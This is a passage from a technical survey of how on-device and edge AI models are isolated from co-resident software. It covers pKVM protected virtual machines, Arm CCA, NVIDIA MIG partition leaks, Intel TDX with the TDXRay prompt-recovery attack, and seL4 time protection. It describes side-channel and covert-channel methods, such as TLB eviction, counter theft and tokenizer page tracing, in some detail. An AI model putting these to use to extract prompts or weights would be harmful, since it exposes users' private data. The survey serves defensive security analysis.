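The threat model assumes an attacker who controls the entire main operating system, including the part of pKVM that manages resources, and wants to steal the model. The model's owner has to trust the small hypervisor, the secure monitor, TrustZone's privileged software and the hardware. Moon and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from the threat model.

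ASGARD trusts TrustZone because TrustZone's software can read all normal memory, including the virtual machine's. Moving the model out of the secure world keeps bugs in the model's software out of the secure world, but a bug in the secure world's privileged software could still expose the model.

ASGARD increased the hypervisor from about 12,000 lines of code to 14,000. The software inside the virtual machine is also part of the trusted computing base (TCB), because a bug there could leak the weights. The researchers cut this software from 28.0 MB to 17.4 MB by turning off 471 of the Linux kernel's 915 options and removing unused programs. It is still much larger than the 1.5 MB secure operating system on a Google Pixel XL. But an attacker who broke into the virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor's checks to reach anything outside it.

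As with the TrustZone systems, a compromised Android system can still read the user's input and the model's answer. The virtual machine returns only the final result, such as an image label, without the confidence scores that would help someone copy the model by querying it.

A compromised Android can also learn something about the model's architecture from the timing of NPU interrupts. It could send false interrupts, making the model continue before the NPU has finished. In the worst case, this might pass raw weights from one layer to the next. Moon and colleagues think it would be hard to extract a model this way because later layers would scramble the values, and they suggest having the hypervisor check that interrupts are genuine. Android could also slow the NPU's clock to make timing attacks more precise, a risk they leave to future work.

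### Protected virtual machines on Android phones

Google already uses pKVM to protect models on phones. The Android Open Source Project's *Use cases* describes how Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, runs its live threat detection models in a protected virtual machine, which is meant to stop attackers from studying or altering them even if the phone's owner has gained root access. The phone maker OPPO uses Android's virtualisation system for an "AI private computing space", which it first applied to detecting fraud and other abuse in apps. Android also compiles parts of its own software in a protected virtual machine. But Android's Linux terminal for developers runs in an unprotected one, so a virtual machine on a phone isn't always hidden from Android.

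In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a system that protects the user's data as well. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a protected virtual machine for assistants that draw on a person's emails, messages and calendar. It is designed to keep this data private even if an attacker takes over Android. AISeal would cover much more of a user's private information than ASGARD does, but an answer would still be exposed once it reached an ordinary app or a screen that Android controls.

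Google calls AISeal "hardware-isolated", but Android's documentation calls a protected virtual machine a "software-secure enclave". Both descriptions are partly right, because the processor enforces the maps but the hypervisor, which is software, writes them. A bug in pKVM could therefore undo the protection.

A chatbot developer can't simply adopt the same approach. According to the Android Open Source Project's notes, the programming interface requires a restricted permission that third-party apps can't get. Some phones also use a different hypervisor. Qualcomm replaced pKVM with its own, Gunyah, according to a company article co-written by Heragu, so ASGARD's changes to pKVM would need rewriting for phones that use Gunyah.

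Android's support for giving devices to virtual machines has developed more slowly. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Getting started with device assignment*, Android 15 let developers test it from the command line but had no interface for apps. The manufacturer also has to supply software for each device. On Google's Pixel 6, for example, the hypervisor would have to reset the AI accelerator through TrustZone. Moon and colleagues expect this to make resets slower and the hypervisor larger.

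### Arm's hardware version

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds a hardware check that even the hypervisor can't change. The chip keeps a table of which "world" owns each page of memory (Mordaunt, 2026, *Confidential Computing on Arm*). Protected virtual machines, called realms, run in their own world, separate from Android's and TrustZone's. The processor and the IOMMU check each access against the table, and only the chip's most privileged firmware can edit it.

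An ordinary hypervisor can therefore manage a realm, but neither it nor TrustZone's secure world can read it. Memory can move between worlds while the device is running, so a phone wouldn't have to set aside gigabytes for a model at start-up. Moon and colleagues add that CCA encrypts a realm's memory, which protects it from someone probing the memory chips. They expect ASGARD's design to work in a realm. Leaving a realm takes more steps than leaving a pKVM virtual machine, so grouping the CPU steps should save more time in a realm.

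The best figures for on-device models come from a simulator. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) ran eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a chatbot with 1.1 billion weights. The processor executed 17% to 22% more instructions in a realm than in an ordinary virtual machine. These counts don't show how much slower the models would run, because Arm's simulator doesn't accurately reproduce cache and memory delays. Because the models ran only on a simulated CPU, the figures can't be compared directly with ASGARD's, which come from a real board with an NPU.

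Abdollahi and colleagues also tested how much hiding the weights protects the training data. Their attacker tried to tell whether a particular image had been used to train a model. Averaged over two models and several data sets, the attacker was right about 79% of the time with full access to the model and 70% when it could only send queries to a realm. A realm therefore reduces the leak, but the model's answers still reveal a good deal about the training data.

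CCA also lets a realm use an accelerator directly, but developers were still adding the necessary support to Linux in July 2026. The realm first verifies the device's identity and condition, using a protocol designed for plug-in cards. Phone NPUs are built into the main chip, and slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list extending the protocol to such devices as an open question. *ACAI* (2023) estimated on a simulator that protected direct access is much faster than encrypting everything sent to an accelerator, with an average overhead of 0.7 times the normal running time instead of 49 times.

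CCA hardware had barely reached the market in 2026, and had not reached phones. *RealmEye* (2026) stated in August that no commercial CCA hardware was available, although Microsoft had announced in November 2025 that its Cobalt 200 server chip implements CCA. The statements may differ because customers could not yet use the chip. Nori's *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (2026) reports that virtual machines on Cobalt 200 became available in November 2026, but an ordinary virtual machine on a chip with CCA is not necessarily a realm. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* describes CCA as an optional feature, so a recent Arm processor may not have it, and buyers of edge devices should check for it by name.

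### What a co-resident app can still learn

A protected virtual machine is very effective against direct reads, but it leaves most of the shared hardware shared.

| Threat | Does ASGARD stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's memory | Yes, even if Android is compromised | The hypervisor controls the second map and the IOMMU |
| Reading leftover data | Mostly | The hypervisor erases memory and resets the NPU before another program can use them |
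| Observing the cache | Only attacks that need shared memory | The virtual machine and other apps use the same processor cores and caches |
| Measuring memory contention | No | Their traffic passes through the same memory controller |

Protection against leftover data depends on the accelerator. A reset that clears the registers may leave traces in the accelerator's internal caches, and some chips have no reliable reset. Android also relies on the hypervisor to clear a device on hand-over and return, as described in the Android Open Source Project's *Device Trees in AVF*. According to the Linux Plumbers slides, pKVM leaves this clearing to manufacturers' drivers, which add to its most privileged code.

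As with a model in TrustZone, the Flush+Reload attack on the embedding table would fail, but Prime+Probe might still work. Preventing Prime+Probe requires a separate defence, such as dividing the last-level cache between virtual machines. No one has shown that an app can recover a conversation from a pKVM virtual machine this way, but Moon and colleagues' tests provide no evidence that it can't.

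A second address map also doesn't stop programs from slowing each other down through contention, so it wouldn't block a covert channel like the one on NVIDIA's Jetson modules. It doesn't prevent Rowhammer either, because both maps let an attacker's program access its own pages.

### When other apps need the accelerator

ASGARD lets the protected virtual machine and other apps take turns using the NPU. While the model is using it, a camera app sharpening a photo has to wait or use the CPU. The virtual machine can release the NPU between requests, and the hand-over is too fast to notice. But a chatbot that held the NPU throughout a long answer could block other apps from using it for many seconds.

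Android can also take the NPU back by force. The hypervisor then resets the NPU, and the driver in the virtual machine detects the loss and stops the model. The weights stay secret, but the user gets no answer. A compromised Android could do this every time, since ASGARD doesn't guarantee that the model will run.

Taking turns on the NPU also creates a signal like the one Kim and colleagues used on desktop GPUs, because an app could notice when its own NPU jobs stall. Nobody has tried this on ASGARD. If a chatbot released the NPU after each answer, the stalls might reveal roughly how long the answer was. Holding the NPU all the time would hide this, but then no other app could use it.

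Handing over a phone's GPU would be more disruptive, because the GPU also draws the screen. Software could instead pass jobs from several virtual machines to one accelerator, but Moon and colleagues note that isolating those jobs from each other remains difficult. The accelerator itself would need to separate each virtual machine's memory and working state, which the NPU on the tested board doesn't do.

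## Multi-Instance GPU: dividing one GPU in hardware

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one NVIDIA GPU into partitions, each with its own compute units, cache and memory bandwidth. This removes most of the direct competition for resources that lets programs on one GPU observe each other. But the partitions still share parts of the hardware and its driver. Researchers have used these shared parts to identify the language model running in another partition and to pass data out of a partition. These attacks all ran on data-centre GPUs. Among NVIDIA's embedded modules, only Jetson Thor has MIG, and none of the studies tested it.

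### What each program gets

Suppose a clinic's on-site server has an NVIDIA A30, a GPU with 56 compute units and 24 GB of memory. A chatbot from one supplier and a scan-reading program from another both need it.

By default, the two programs take turns on the whole GPU, so each can time the other's turns. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) would let them run at the same time. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, advise against MPS for users who don't trust each other. MPS runs everyone's jobs in a single context, the GPU's equivalent of a process, and doesn't keep an error in one job from affecting the others, so a crash in the scan reader could stop the chatbot too.

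With MIG, each program gets 28 compute units and 12 GB of memory, along with its own sections of the GPU's L2 cache, its own memory controllers and the connections between them. Both programs run at once, and neither can push the other's data out of the L2 cache. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on an NVIDIA H100, so Prime+Probe on that cache fails between partitions.

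| Method | Compute units | GPU memory | L2 cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Whole GPU, in turns | Shared | Shared |
| MPS | Shared at the same time | Shared | Shared |
| vGPU (NVIDIA's software for virtual machines) | Whole GPU, in turns | Divided | Shared |
| MIG | Divided | Divided | Divided |

MIG separates partitions from each other, but two programs in the same partition still take turns, so the time-slicing leak remains between them. MIG also has no effect on the processor's caches, so it wouldn't stop the attacks described earlier that recover a local chatbot's text from them.

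### The address cache that MIG left whole

The GPU uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical ones. Each translation can take several memory reads, so the GPU keeps recent translations in a cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The A30 and the larger A100 have three levels of TLB. The first two levels serve small groups of compute units, so each TLB at those levels belongs to one partition, while the third level serves the whole GPU.

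Zhang and colleagues found this by changing a translation in GPU memory without clearing the TLB. If a program still reached the old location, the TLB still held the old translation; if it reached the new one, other translations had pushed the old one out. They repeated the test to work out the size of each TLB level. The third level stayed the same size when they turned MIG on, and a program in one partition could push out another partition's translations.

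Ordinary programs rarely need the third level. A second-level TLB on these GPUs has 2,048 entries, each covering 16 pages of 2 MB:

2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB

No partition has more than 40 GB of memory, so a model's translations normally fit in the second level, and a running chatbot leaves few traces in the shared level. With so little activity there, a deliberate signal is easy to detect.

Zhang and colleagues used it to build a covert channel. The sender is malicious code hidden in the victim's AI software, and the receiver is an ordinary program in another partition. The third level has two halves, each with a small overflow buffer. The sender disturbs one half to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The receiver times its own memory accesses to find out which half has lost its translations.

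The channel carried 31 kilobits per second between two partitions of an A30, with 0.21% of bits wrong. It worked almost as well on an A100 rented from a commercial cloud. When the victim's partition on the A100 was also training a model, the error rate rose to 0.47% and the speed fell to 25 kilobits per second, which is still enough to send a page of 3,000 characters in about a second.

The attacker first has to get malicious code into the victim's software, but an administrator might use a partition to contain software that may have such code in it. Even if the clinic had cut the chatbot off from the network, hidden code in the chatbot could pass conversations to the scan reader, which might have a connection.

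In a preliminary test without a cooperating sender, the researchers tried to identify which of six AI frameworks (software for building and running models, such as PyTorch) another partition was using, and they were right every time. The name of a framework reveals far less than the contents of a conversation would. The method also relies on patterns from the first 30 seconds of training, so the attacker has to be watching when the program starts.

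Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened an internal ticket but had sent them no update by the time they published. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA has since said it mitigated the leak in Hopper, the generation after the A30 and A100.

Dividing the third level on the older cards would require new hardware, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that monitors the shared TLB from a spare partition and floods the TLB when it detects unusual activity. The program disrupted the channel without slowing another user's training, but it takes up a partition and uses extra power.

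### Job timings that cross the divided cache

Gu and colleagues found a different leak on the H100, a Hopper GPU. It involves memory barriers, which make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. A barrier in one partition slightly slows certain reads in the others, even though each partition has its own section of the L2 cache.

On Hopper GPUs, starting a job automatically triggers a barrier. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, starts about 19,000 jobs to answer one prompt. An attacker in another partition can follow the pattern of those jobs by measuring how long its own reads take.

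The researchers used this rhythm to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with an average F1 score of 94.28%. For GPT-Neo, they also determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens, with 97.4% accuracy. The attack requires the model to handle one request at a time, because overlapping answers are hard to tell apart. This is realistic for a chatbot on a small on-site server.

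Other programs on the GPU would make the attack harder. The leak carried at most 1.57 kilobits per second when used as a covert channel, and two other busy programs cut that rate by 40% to 50%. Gu and colleagues didn't repeat the identification test with other programs running.

On the A30 and A100, starting a job doesn't trigger a barrier, so this attack on language models fails. Buying a newer GPU therefore replaces one known leak with another. Gu and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in June 2025, but drivers released through July 2025 didn't stop it. They suggest running extra barriers in a spare partition as noise, or combining a model's many short jobs into fewer long ones, though the second would take a lot of programming.

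### PAGE404: leaks through page migration

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) attacks MIG on NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper chip, which joins a 72-core Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU. Each has its own memory, but the GPU can also read the CPU's memory directly. Those reads are slower, so the chip counts how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB region of CPU memory. By default, after 256 accesses to a region, the chip alerts the driver, which moves the page in use to GPU memory.

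The chip has only 256 of these counters, in eight groups of 32, and all partitions share them. When a group is full, the chip has to discard one region's count before it can track another. The covert channel works like this:

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages until the count is just short of 256.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own memory to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
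3. The receiver makes the last few reads. If its page moves to GPU memory, the bit is 0. If the page stays where it is, the chip has lost the count and the bit is 1.

This carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two groups of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

An attacker monitoring the same counters could tell ten small numerical programs apart with 94% accuracy. However, the researchers had first changed how those programs allocated memory so that the GPU would read from the CPU's memory. A chatbot that keeps its whole model in GPU memory would barely affect the counters.

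The second leak requires no change to the victim. Users of different partitions on a GH200 work in separate containers but share one GPU driver. When the driver is busy starting the victim's jobs or allocating the victim's memory, it takes longer to move the attacker's memory page. The attacker measures this delay thousands of times a second and needs no special privileges to do so.

The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with up to 94% accuracy. When they trained their classifier on one cloud provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the attack would work on a machine the attacker hasn't been able to study. They also identified which of 25 CPU-only benchmarks was running, with up to 89% accuracy.

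Nazaraliyev and colleagues could also estimate the combined length of a prompt and its answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They used only 20 prompts and one model, Gemma 3 1B, which took about 40 seconds to generate 128 tokens. A larger model in Gao and colleagues' desktop tests was about 30 times as fast. At that speed, the attacker would get far fewer measurements per token, so the estimate would probably be worse.

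NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It argues that the leak is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection between the CPU and GPU. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't depend on sharing NVLink. They are right about the driver, which the containers share even when they don't share NVLink. NVIDIA's claim that the leak is coarse is fair for the side channels, none of which recovered any text, but not for the covert channel, which can carry an exact copy of a conversation if the victim's software contains malicious code.

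The researchers propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each user a separate driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support it on Arm processors such as the GH200's.

### MIG on Jetson Thor

Jetson Thor is a high-end module for robots, vehicles and medical devices. It gained MIG in 2026 with JetPack 7.2, a release of NVIDIA's software for Jetson modules. A user's guide on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU in Kubernetes (MicroK8s) on Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor*, reports that MIG doesn't work on JetPack 7.0 or 7.1.

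NVIDIA describes two partitions, one with 12 compute units for AI and graphics and one with 8 for tasks such as robot control. It promises each one "dedicated compute, cache, and memory bandwidth". The technical documentation, NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, promises "hardware-level isolation" and suggests partitions for separate applications or tenants. (It lists the smaller partition with 6 compute units, but a test described in the forum post *Jetson Thor MIG support* also found 8.)

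NVIDIA mainly wants predictable timing on Thor, so that a busy language model doesn't delay the software that steers a robot. For that purpose it promises "minimal interference" rather than none, but a delay too small to affect the robot can still carry information to an attacker.

Memory is the biggest difference from a server GPU. Thor has unified memory, and according to *Jetson Thor MIG support* both partitions use it. NVIDIA's list of partitions shows 0.00 GiB of memory for each. Page tables therefore have to keep the two programs' data apart, as they do without MIG. A partition on Thor also may not protect against Rowhammer, because that protection depends on separate memory.

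MIG doesn't divide the CPU, and programs on the CPU use the same memory as the GPU. A covert channel like the one Dagli and colleagues built on older Jetson modules might therefore still work, as might Patwari and colleagues' method of identifying a model from the module's total memory use. In another forum thread, *Can we fix the number of GPU Cores used during a TensorRT*, a Thor owner with two partitions reported that tegrastats still seems to show totals for the whole system.

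The set-up also needs checking. According to the guide to MicroK8s, a small version of Kubernetes, every group of containers still gets the whole GPU even with MIG turned on, so an administrator could wrongly believe that two suppliers' programs were in separate partitions. Another user reported in *SoC Engines Don't Work When MIG Is Enabled on Jetson Thor* that the chip's other accelerators stopped working with MIG on.

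### Whether the known leaks reach Thor

Nobody has reported testing these attacks on Thor, and its design makes some of them more plausible than others. The counter-based attack on the GH200 relies on pages moving from CPU memory to GPU memory. Thor's CPU and GPU share one memory, so that attack probably wouldn't work in its present form.

The driver leak is more likely to exist on Thor, because programs in its two partitions run under one operating system and presumably use the same driver. The attacker couldn't time page moves, so it would need another way to measure how busy the driver is.

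Thor's GPU belongs to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. It may still have both NVIDIA's fix for the TLB leak and the barriers that expose job timings. Researchers could check for the barriers fairly easily by repeating Gu and colleagues' timing test between Thor's two partitions.

### Modules without MIG

JetPack 7.2 also runs on the older Jetson Orin modules, but NVIDIA announced MIG only for Thor. On an Orin, programs normally take turns on the GPU, which is called time slicing. Programs also take turns on some small servers. AWS recommends time slicing for its g6 machines because their low-power L4 cards don't support MIG.

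The owner of such a device must rely on the measures described earlier, such as keeping untrusted programs off the GPU and restricting tegrastats. Even on Thor, a third program has to share one of the two partitions. A private chatbot could have the smaller partition to itself while the desktop and other apps use the larger, but the chatbot would then run on 8 of the GPU's 20 compute units. Running software from untrusted suppliers on a second module would separate it more completely, because the two modules would share neither memory nor a driver.

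## Intel TDX and TDXRay: confidential virtual machines on edge servers

A confidential virtual machine hides its data from the server it runs on. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host (the server's own operating system and hypervisor) can't read it. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed in *TDXRay* (2026) that the host can still reconstruct a chatbot's prompts by observing which parts of the encrypted memory the chatbot uses. They found the signals this attack relies on in three Intel server processors, the kind of hardware an on-site server might use. The attacker has to control the host, so the result doesn't show that one virtual machine can read another's prompts.

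### What a confidential virtual machine adds

If an outside firm maintains the clinic's on-site server, it controls the hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of every virtual machine, including the one that runs the chatbot. Anyone who breaks into the hypervisor can read that memory too. A shop, factory or telecom site that relies on a contractor to maintain its server has the same problem.

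TDX gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, which stays inside the processor's memory controller. If the host tries to read the virtual machine's memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. On a phone, the hypervisor controls a protected virtual machine's second address map. Under TDX, a small program signed by Intel, called the TDX module, manages that map instead. The host can request changes to the map but can't redirect the virtual machine's memory.

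The third part is attestation, which proves to a remote party what software is running. The processor measures the software as the virtual machine starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to Intel. The chatbot's supplier can check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one before sending its model. Attestation doesn't show that the software is free of leaks, so a chatbot with a leaky tokenizer would still pass.

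Intel offers TDX only on recent server processors. AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, also encrypts memory and stops the host from remapping it. *TDXRay* (2026), AMD's response to the attack, covers its EPYC Embedded processors as well as its main server line, so SEV-SNP isn't confined to large data centres.

If the clinic's scan reader and chatbot each have their own virtual machine, an ordinary hypervisor already keeps the scan reader out of the chatbot's memory. Encryption helps if the scan reader escapes its virtual machine and takes over the host. Physical attacks are a separate threat that matters more at the edge, where machines are easier to reach. *If it's shared, it's vulnerable* (Kaiser, 2026) lists one that uses about $1,000 of parts to extract keys from TDX, SEV and NVIDIA's H100.

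### Bringing the GPU inside

Some of NVIDIA's recent GPUs can join the protected area. They include the H100 and B200, which are data-centre products, and the RTX PRO 6000, which would be a more likely choice for an on-site server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works:

1. The host assigns the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine.
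2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key.
3. The GPU provides signed evidence that it is genuine and runs the right firmware. Programs can use it only after this check succeeds.
4. The driver encrypts data with the shared key and puts it in ordinary memory, in an area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it internally.

The bounce buffer is necessary because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. Newer hardware can encrypt the connection to the GPU and skip the buffer, but the processor, GPU and firmware must all support this.

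In confidential mode, the GPU turns off its performance counters and a hardware debugging port, and it limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health data. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also found that NVIDIA's profiler no longer traced work on the GPU and that some GPU timers were unreliable. NVIDIA restricts these tools because an attacker could use them as side channels. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode. The attestation report shows this mode, so a remote party can refuse to send data to the GPU.

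Giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine also removes the leaks from time slicing and between MIG partitions, since no other virtual machine uses it. But if the clinic's server has only one GPU, the scan reader must run on the CPU or share the chatbot's virtual machine.

### What the host can still observe

The host still has to manage the server's memory, for instance when it moves a virtual machine to another computer, so TDX lets it block a page temporarily. If the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, the processor pauses the virtual machine and reports the page to the host. A malicious host can record the page, unblock it and let the virtual machine continue. By repeating this, the host can list the pages in the order the virtual machine used them.

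A page can hold dozens of table entries, so the host also checks the cache by trying to read each 64-byte block in the page. The host gets no real data, but the processor handles the read differently if the virtual machine has just used that block, and the host can detect the difference. Rauscher, Wilke and Weissteiner (2025) had already recovered an encryption key from a TDX virtual machine with a related cache attack that didn't need the shared memory Flush+Reload requires.

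Hornetz and colleagues used these signals to monitor llama.cpp's tokenizer. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a table of thousands of short lists. A public formula assigns each piece to a list, and the tokenizer goes through that list until it finds a match.

In the paper's example, "Hello" is on a list that begins with "PAINT". The tokenizer reads the entry for "PAINT", moves on to "Hello" and stops. The host can see that the second entry was either "Hello" or "fection", which are side by side in memory. Only "Hello" is on the same list as "PAINT", so the host knows the tokenizer read "Hello".

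Encryption can't prevent this, because the contents of the table are public. The secret is which entries the tokenizer reads, and the host learns that from their locations. A company with its own private vocabulary would be harder to attack, but most companies adapt a public model and keep its vocabulary. The attack doesn't reveal the model's weights, because the order in which a model reads them doesn't depend on their values.

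### How much of the prompt the host recovered

The main tests used an Intel Xeon 6736P and two small models with about a billion weights each. The victim processed each prompt once. For 500 one-sentence questions, the researchers used edit distance to score how closely the recovered text matched the original, with 100% for an exact match.

The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that don't end up in the final sequence, so the raw record contains repetitions. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out the question. In a second test, they searched the raw record for details from 500 invented customer profiles.

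| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 57% | 63% |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

A user would be unlikely to notice the attack, because tokenizing a question while the host was monitoring took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3.

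The attacker first has to find the table in the virtual machine's memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts, though the researchers estimate that a better method would need only about 120. The table then stays in place until the chatbot restarts, which could be months later on an on-site server.

These figures assume that the attacker has already found the table. The virtual machine also had only one processor core, and the model ran on the CPU. Using a confidential GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenization normally happens on the CPU. But a server that handles several requests at once would mix their lookups, and TDXRay doesn't test how well the attack works in that case.

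The model's answer may be exposed too. Hornetz and colleagues expect that the host could monitor the detokenizer's table in the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Was the attacker the host or a neighbour?

In the TDXRay paper, the attacker has full control of the hypervisor, and the project's website describes a malicious or compromised cloud operator. The attack relies on blocking a virtual machine's pages, which only the host can do, so a neighbouring virtual machine couldn't carry it out as described. This contradicts a conference talk in June 2026 by Kaiser, an engineer at NVIDIA, who said TDXRay read a prompt "from one VM to another". The slides describe the attacker as a "co-tenant", another customer on the same processor.

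TDXRay is therefore weak evidence about co-residency attacks in the usual sense. A malicious scan reader in its own virtual machine would have to take over the host before it could use TDXRay's attack. Without TDX, taking over the host would let it read the chatbot's memory directly, so TDX still makes the chatbot harder to attack.

Kaiser recommends giving each customer a separate server, which would stop neighbours from watching the cache. But the maintenance firm would still control the host on the clinic's server and could still use TDXRay.

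As with protected virtual machines on phones, a neighbour might still learn something by using Prime+Probe on the shared cache, but its signal would be much less precise than the host's. Hornetz and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

### Who is responsible for the leak

Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels of this kind. In *TDXRay* (2026), a short response to the paper, Intel calls the attack an "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware and says software inside the virtual machine can prevent it. AMD takes a similar position on SEV-SNP and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 also excluded leaks of memory access patterns, "despite the known risk".

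Intel refers developers to its guide to side channels. *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) recommends data-oblivious programming and advises administrators not to run two virtual machines on one processor core. Keeping virtual machines on separate cores can't help when the administrator is the attacker. Data-oblivious programming would work, but the guide is mainly about passwords and encryption keys, and it tells most programmers to use existing libraries that already have this protection. A chatbot developer could follow that advice for encryption without realizing that the tokenizer also needs protection.

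Hornetz and colleagues suggest changing TDX so that a virtual machine can forbid the host from blocking its pages, since many virtual machines never need to move. They also suggest changing the cache so that the host's reads no longer reveal what the virtual machine has used. Until then, software inside the virtual machine could watch for an unusual number of page faults (the pauses that blocked pages cause), although the researchers didn't test this.

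### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

An oblivious table uses data-oblivious programming to make all lookups appear the same from outside. Hornetz and colleagues found that one made lookups take 52 to 369 times as long. Each still took only microseconds, so they consider the slowdown acceptable for short prompts. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on a server with TDX and an H100, and found that it roughly tripled the average wait for the first token.

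Their own design is faster. It keeps several copies of the table, each in a different secret order, and uses each copy for a limited number of lookups before reshuffling it in the background while the others take over. The software also splits long prompts into chunks so the CPU can tokenize one chunk while the GPU works on the previous one.

With 100,000-word prompts, three of the four tested models produced their first token 2% to 4% sooner than with an ordinary tokenizer, presumably because of the chunking. With 2,000-word prompts, they took about twice as long as with the ordinary one. The fourth and smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, was at least 40% slower even with long prompts, because the GPU processed them too quickly for the shuffling to keep up.

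This design is a poor fit for many edge servers, which often run small models and answer short questions. The copies take 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, and the design assumes that the processor can shuffle 26 to 40 of them at once. The test machine had 64 virtual processors. The host can still see the length of the prompt. Protecting the tokenizer also doesn't protect an embedding table that the CPU reads.

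Neither team reports that a standard inference engine has adopted such a fix. The TDXRay attack worked on llama.cpp, and Lee and colleagues found that Hugging Face's tokenizer library also reads memory locations that depend on the text. They wrote that a practical oblivious tokenizer was an open problem before their work, so the usual engines probably didn't have one in mid-2026. Turning on TDX doesn't provide this protection, so an operator who needs it should ask for it specifically.

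### What confidential inference costs

Measured slowdowns vary widely. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared ordinary and confidential cloud servers at a fixed rate of requests. The first token took 21.8% longer with Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Total output fell by about 15% and 17%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential speed.)

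Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on B200 GPUs with well-tuned software, but 30% to 40% with some standard set-ups. NVIDIA says confidential inference can reach 98% of normal speed.

Much of the difference comes from how software sends work to the GPU. Each job takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit in confidential mode because the command has to be encrypted. In a test that imitated a language model with about 181 jobs per step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the software submitted jobs one by one, but only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds when it recorded them all in advance and submitted them together.

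An on-site server with one user can't spread the submission overhead over many requests processed together, as a busy data centre can, so it depends more on software that submits jobs in groups. Neither benchmark tested the RTX PRO 6000, and the clinic would need to measure its own model on the server it plans to buy.

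## Time protection: dividing and clearing the shared hardware state

Trusted execution environments and protected virtual machines don't stop a co-resident program from timing a model's use of shared hardware. Time protection is a set of operating-system measures against such leaks. The system divides the caches it can, clears other shared state whenever it switches between programs that don't trust each other, and makes every switch take the same time. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) built these measures into seL4, a small operating-system kernel. They closed every leak they tested on an embedded Arm chip and all but one on an Intel desktop processor. Time protection doesn't cover contention between programs using memory at the same moment, or the internal state of a GPU or neural processor (NPU).

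### What happens at each switch

seL4 has machine-checked proofs that it keeps programs out of each other's memory, but the proofs ignore timing. Ge and colleagues put programs that trust each other into one security domain and protect only the switches between domains. The chatbot and its helper programs could form one domain and the note-taking app another. When a domain's turn ends, the kernel does the following:

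1. It blocks the old domain's interrupts, so a device can't disturb the next domain's turn.
2. It switches to a separate copy of the kernel that belongs to the next domain.
3. It clears the L1 caches, the stored address translations and the branch predictor, which guesses the instructions a program will run next.
4. It loads the little data that the kernel copies still share, so later accesses take a predictable time.
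5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the turn ended.

The separate kernels are necessary because system calls leave traces too. On the Intel processor, two programs with separate parts of the cache but a shared kernel could still communicate at 395 bits per second.

The wait hides how long the clearing takes. Before clearing the L1 data cache, the processor has to save any changed data to slower memory, so the switch takes longer when a program has changed more data. Without the wait, a receiver on the Arm chip could learn about 1.4 bits from each switch.

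### Cache colouring

Clearing a large cache at every switch would be slow, and it wouldn't help when two cores use the cache at once. The kernel can divide such a cache by choosing which physical memory each program gets. A page's physical address determines which group of cache sets its data can use, called the page's colour. Programs whose pages have different colours can't push each other's data out of the cache, so Prime+Probe fails between them.

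colours = cache size ÷ (number of ways × page size)

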